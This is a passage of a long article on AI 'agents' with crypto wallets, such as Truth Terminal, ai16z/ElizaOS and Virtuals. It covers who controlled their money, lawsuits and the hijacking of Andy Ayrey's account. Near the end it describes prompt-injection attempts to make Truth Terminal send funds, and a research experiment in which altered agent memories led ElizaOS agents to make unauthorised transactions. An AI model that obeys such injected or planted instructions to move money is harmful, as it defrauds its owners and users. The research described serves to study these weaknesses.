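Token holders did badly. The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026) reports that Burwick Law filed a class action in New York in April 2026 against Walters, Eliza Labs and affiliates. The complaint alleged that they had advertised ai16z as a fund run by an autonomous AI when Walters and other insiders controlled it, and had diluted holders' shares during the exchange of ai16z for elizaOS. Walters called the claim "ridiculous" but said the project could not afford to fight it. He settled by giving the remaining treasury and available funds to a group of holders. No court ruled on whether the allegations were true.

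In August Walters declared the token dead, announced that the foundation was winding down, and said he would start again with the intellectual property. He promised never to let a token "come close to Eliza again". This is awkward for holders who believed that a token gave them a stake in an AI project, because they had helped to pay for software that anyone may use for free and Walters owns the intellectual property.

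Virtuals has held more of its value, and about $21 million of VIRTUAL changed hands on a typical day in August 2026. That shows continuing demand for the token but gives little indication of whether anyone uses the agents. Fartcoin never came with software or a plan to build any, yet it was worth $134 million that month, hundreds of times The Defiant's figure for ai16z. Token prices, including VIRTUAL's, are evidently a poor guide to which projects produced something useful. It is unclear what became of Zerebro and its ZerePy framework.

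## Ayrey's response and who controlled the money, October 2024 to 2026

In the first days of GOAT's rise, Ayrey said he was "not a crypto person at all". Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* described him as surprised that his experiment had taken up a coin. By December, he owned a lot of cryptocurrency, and CoinDesk (2024) had put him in the top ten of its list of the most influential people in crypto, alongside Donald Trump and Larry Fink, the head of the investment firm BlackRock.

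### What Ayrey gained

On 21 October 2024 Ayrey disclosed that he personally held 1.25 million GOAT, in addition to the 1.93 million in Truth Terminal's wallet. He said that people had given him the tokens and that he had not traded them. In a post quoted in IQ.wiki's *Andy Ayrey*, he wrote that trading on his "insider knowledge" would go against his integrity, though he hoped to benefit from the coin. At the price of about $0.70 that Lazar gave four days later, Ayrey's tokens were worth roughly $875,000.

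The promise ruled out almost any sale that Ayrey had not announced well in advance, because he approved posts that could move a coin's price and so always knew something that other traders did not. It is unclear whether he later sold any of his GOAT.

Ayrey also wrote that the bot's wallet was "managed by me" and promised to leave its tokens alone until he had moved the wallet to a trust or similar body with a transparent way of making decisions.

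The bot's wealth soon grew much larger. *An AI became a crypto millionaire*, Walker's October 2025 BBC article, gives two figures for its peak in early 2025, about $50 million in the bot's wallet and more than $66 million in crypto holdings. The higher figure may include other wallets. GOAT can't have made up much of either, because even at the coin's highest market value, $1.3 billion according to Pirate Wires, 1.93 million GOAT would have been worth only about $2.5 million. Most of the fortune was probably in other coins that traders had sent. Fartcoin is the obvious candidate, because its holders also gave tokens to the bot, and 2% of all Fartcoin would have been worth $48 million at its January peak. Unless somebody sold near the top, most of that value has since disappeared.

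Walker reports that Ayrey and the bot both praised GOAT online, which added to its publicity. Ayrey could gain from this without selling any tokens, because attention to the coin also brought attention to his research. By the end of October 2024 he employed a chief technology officer and a head of security.

### What he said about the craze

In a post on the day of his disclosure, Ayrey described the "crypto AI agents" story others were promoting as the least interesting part of what was happening. He was more interested in how language models produce new ideas and how those ideas then shape later models. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* quotes him calling the affair "a study in memetic contagion", meaning the spread of ideas from person to person.

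But only about a week earlier, Ayrey had been planning to let the bot see its wallet balance and act on it, according to Ettinger's *Is an AI that developed its own meme-based religion about to become...*. Either he had changed his mind, or he was willing to build the feature for a story he found boring.

In the interview with Agnew, Ayrey said that Truth Terminal talked like a teenage boy but reasoned like a toddler, and that many people were making a lot of money from the output of what was "basically — a baby".

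He also doubted that "agent" was the right word for his bot, because he couldn't tell where the agent was. The model's output had persuaded him to do things for it, and the ideas in its posts had led strangers to create coins. The account itself posted only after he had picked a path through the model's possible answers. His doubt matters because investors in the projects that followed bought tokens on the understanding that Truth Terminal had shown what an AI agent could do with money.

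A year later, Ayrey told Walker that other people would enter the field "just doing it as a grift", without considering the wider consequences. By contrast, he described himself as a custodian who kept the bot from doing harm. He did not name ai16z, Virtuals Protocol or Zerebro in any of these remarks, so they amount to general criticism of the craze. It is unclear what he thought of Zerebro's use of his Infinite Backrooms transcripts.

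After traders had bombarded the bot with messages for months, Ayrey did act on his misgivings in one respect, by building a filter that reduced its exchanges about crypto. The filter probably lost him some publicity. It also showed how much control he had over what the bot talked about, since he could change it by changing what the model read.

### Truth Collective and Upward Spiral

In January 2025 Ayrey set up a foundation through which human custodians could help Truth Terminal enter into contracts. Walker calls it the Truth Collective and says it is meant to own the bot's wallets, intellectual property and other digital assets until the law allows AIs to own property. Ayrey's stated goal is for the bot to "own itself".

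A foundation of this kind still leaves people in charge. Pirate Wires reports that Truth Terminal had repeatedly offered to give Ayrey all its memecoin money. If the custodians had to act on the bot's output, they would have to hand the money to Ayrey, who trained it on his own conversations and chooses among its answers. If they may refuse, they decide what happens to the money. The arrangement could still protect the money from Ayrey's own interests if the custodians are independent of him, but it is unclear who they are. In October 2025 Walker was still writing that the Truth Collective "will be" a non-profit, and it is unclear whether it has since taken over the wallets.

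Ayrey's other venture, Upward Spiral, is a research lab funded by two venture capital firms and an independent investor. It works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on good values. The large AI companies try to control a few powerful models, but Ayrey wants many, each trained on the stories and values of a particular community, so that one bad actor would have less influence over the whole. He suggested to Pirate Wires that an indigenous group could train a model on its oral traditions, or the people of a region could train one to look after local ecosystems.

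The lab has been prompting models to write about futures in which AI doesn't kill people or ruin the planet, and keeps the results as training data. Ayrey told Agnew that several trillion words or word fragments of hopeful text, spread widely enough, would make later models better by nature. Upward Spiral has also brought people with backgrounds in child development and dream analysis into a forum with Truth Terminal. Ayrey hoped to add a specialist in childhood trauma, partly because of things he doesn't let the bot post. He reported that the bot had become sweeter and more generous.

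Truth Terminal is an awkward example for this theory. By Ayrey's account, about 500 megabytes of text turned Meta's ordinary model into an obscene troll, so somebody else could presumably do the same to a well-raised one. Many kinder models might drown out a troll in public discussion, but they wouldn't stop a harmful system from stealing money or breaking into computers. Variety is also hard to maintain when everyone has the same incentives. The agent boom produced thousands of coins and many bots with different personalities, but a large share of the bots ended up promoting tokens. Upward Spiral's customers would decide for themselves what counts as a good AI, so the same thing could happen again.

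As of October 2025, the lab was also building Loria, an open-source platform where people and AI agents could talk to one another. It is unclear how far Loria or the lab has progressed since.

### Who controlled the money

Headlines about an AI millionaire conflated several different abilities. A bot can attract money without holding the keys to it, have access to a key while people decide what it buys, or express a wish to spend money but be unable to act until somebody approves. The table applies these distinctions to the four best-known cases.

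| | Attracted money | Held the keys | Decided on spending | Acted without a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | Yes, a grant and gifts | No, Ayrey held them | It expressed wishes, and Ayrey decided | No |
| Luna (Virtuals) | Indirectly, through interest in its token | Its software could send payments; unclear who else could | Partly, within campaigns | Partly, after a prompt or trigger |
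| AI Marc (ai16z) | People raised the fund | Unclear | Planned, using people's tips | Still in a closed trial in December 2024 |
| Zerebro | Indirectly, through interest in its token | Its developer gave it a wallet with some money | Reportedly, in creating a token | Reportedly, for that task |

Truth Terminal was best at attracting money and had almost none of the other abilities. Ayrey later connected it to a program called World Interface, which he says lets it run its own computer, browse the web and talk to other AIs, but it still could not post without him. He told Walker that letting it post alone would be easy but "irresponsible". When it was about to write something truly horrible, he said, he prompted it for alternatives.

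Likewise, Ettinger found that whoever controlled the wallet moved most of the bitcoin from Andreessen through a series of other wallets, with no sign that the bot was involved. Sceptics pointed out at the time that the later fortune came from gifts, not from trading with the original $50,000.

The bot received its GOAT as gifts, and traders did much of the promoting. Later accounts have given the bot more of the credit. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* (2025) cites it as the most famous agent with cryptocurrency and describes it as receiving a wallet of GOAT and promoting the contents to a value of over $1 million.

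Luna went further, because its software did send payments. The interview by When Shift Happens introduces Luna as "an AI agent worth $17M", which was almost certainly the market value of its token rather than money Luna held. A token's buyer pays its seller, so the agent receives nothing unless it owns some of the tokens or collects a fee. On Virtuals' bonding curves, most of the trading fee went to the agent's human creator.

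The settlement with ai16z's holders left open the important question of who could move the fund's money, but people certainly made the plans for bringing in more. IQ.wiki describes proposals on the project's governance forum for a launchpad that would take a share of launch fees and require buyers to hold ai16z.

Zerebro comes closest to the popular idea of an agent with money, if its developer's account of how it created its own token is accurate. But the developer gave it the task and the money, and a single purchase is poor evidence of how a bot would manage its finances over months.

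A person who pastes a private key into an agent's software usually keeps a copy, so both the person and the agent can spend the money. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that private keys are poorly suited to autonomous agents because whoever holds a key has complete control. It recommends wallets that restrict an agent's spending with a cap, a time limit and a list of approved recipients. These wallets would also let a person revoke the agent's authority or require approval for large payments.

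### The hijacking of Ayrey's account

Early on 29 October 2024, while on holiday in Thailand, Ayrey learned from his chief technology officer and head of security that somebody had taken over his personal X account and was using it to advertise a memecoin. According to Ayrey, the attacker had used fake documents to impersonate him to the company that managed his website's domain. Whoever controls a domain can usually receive email sent to it, so the attacker probably got into the X account by resetting its password. Ayrey needed three days to recover the account.

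Some traders suspected that Ayrey had staged the attack to sell a coin. Walker reports that an independent blockchain investigator supported his story and connected the attack to a larger hacking operation. Ayrey told Pirate Wires that the culprit was a man in Australia who was losing the proceeds in online casinos.

The attacker did not gain access to the wallets or Truth Terminal's own account. Followers knew that Ayrey spoke for the project, so a false message in his name could be enough to persuade them to buy a coin. His team later moved the bot's assets to a more secure wallet.

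Ayrey's control also gave the money some protection, although it was a weakness when an attacker could impersonate him. Many people tried prompt injection on Truth Terminal, writing messages to trick the model into sending them funds. Lazar considered this pointless because the bot could act only through Ayrey. Software that makes its own payments lacks that safeguard. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers slightly altered the stored memories of agents built with ElizaOS, the framework behind ai16z. The altered memories could induce the agents to make unauthorised transactions because no person had to approve them.

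### What observers made of it

Lazar noted that markets and laws were designed for people, whose speed, numbers and motives are fairly predictable. AI agents, he argued, would have different strengths and weaknesses. Releasing them into the economy would resemble a vast automated security test that nobody had organised, and their operators could profit from every weakness the agents found. He expected sudden market crashes like those that followed the introduction of high-speed trading, and thought the next wave of agents would have operators with "less noble intentions" than Ayrey.

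Ayrey was particularly worried about agents interacting. Truth Terminal gave out its Solana address after an exchange with Fi, another AI account with its own coin. Swarms of simpler bots were already promoting memecoins on X at the time. GOAT is reasonable evidence that such interactions are hard to predict. It is much weaker evidence that agents find loopholes, because people made the coin, bought it and approved the posts.

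Lazar didn't want governments to ban agents from the economy. He doubted that anyone could reliably detect them, and he thought they might eventually serve people well as financial representatives. He also thought small shocks such as GOAT could help institutions prepare, as a vaccine prepares the body. One objection is that any such benefit came at the expense of people who bought near the top.

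Kevin Munger, a political scientist at the European University Institute, said in Walker's article that Truth Terminal pointed towards the use of such tools "to convince people to send their owners money". He expected cybercriminals to be among the first to use them, though he did not accuse Ayrey of anything illegal. The case supports him on who receives the money, since every gift went to a wallet Ayrey controlled, but it supports him less on persuasion. Andreessen gave because the bot amused him, while most later donors were trying to raise the price of coins they owned. A criminal who copied Ayrey's method would need to attract speculators as well as have a charming bot.

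Fabian Stelzer, an AI researcher who founded a platform for making agents, compared the public to an audience that wants to suspend its disbelief. He told Walker that today's models have no desires and are "kind of dead" between prompts, but that pretending otherwise could be useful practice for a time when agents are more real. This explains much of the fun around Truth Terminal, but it doesn't fully explain why GOAT fell by half after a spelling mistake. An audience that knows it is watching a performance shouldn't panic at signs of a human performer. Some buyers evidently believed that the bot was acting alone, or at least thought that other buyers believed it and would sell if they stopped believing.

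### Agents with money in 2025 and 2026

Since the boom, developers have made it much easier for software to pay for things, but there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors of AI Harm* describes x402, a standard that lets websites charge agents in stablecoins (cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady value), and AP2, a payment protocol from Google and a group of payment companies. By May 2026 Cambridge Judge Business School was reporting that autonomous software carried out financial transactions with no human involved. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that depend on a human sponsor from agents whose income covers their costs, and finds only limited evidence that agents could cover their costs over long periods. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026),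 a study of the AI agents' social network Moltbook, quotes an agent saying it wanted to be the first "to pay my own server bills" while it ran on subscriptions that humans paid for. A language model can easily write such a sentence without any means of acting on it, as Truth Terminal did in 2024. In August 2026 Allen and colleagues wrote that supporters of paying agents in cryptocurrency had mostly shown that such payments were possible, and still needed to measure whether they worked better than ordinary ones.
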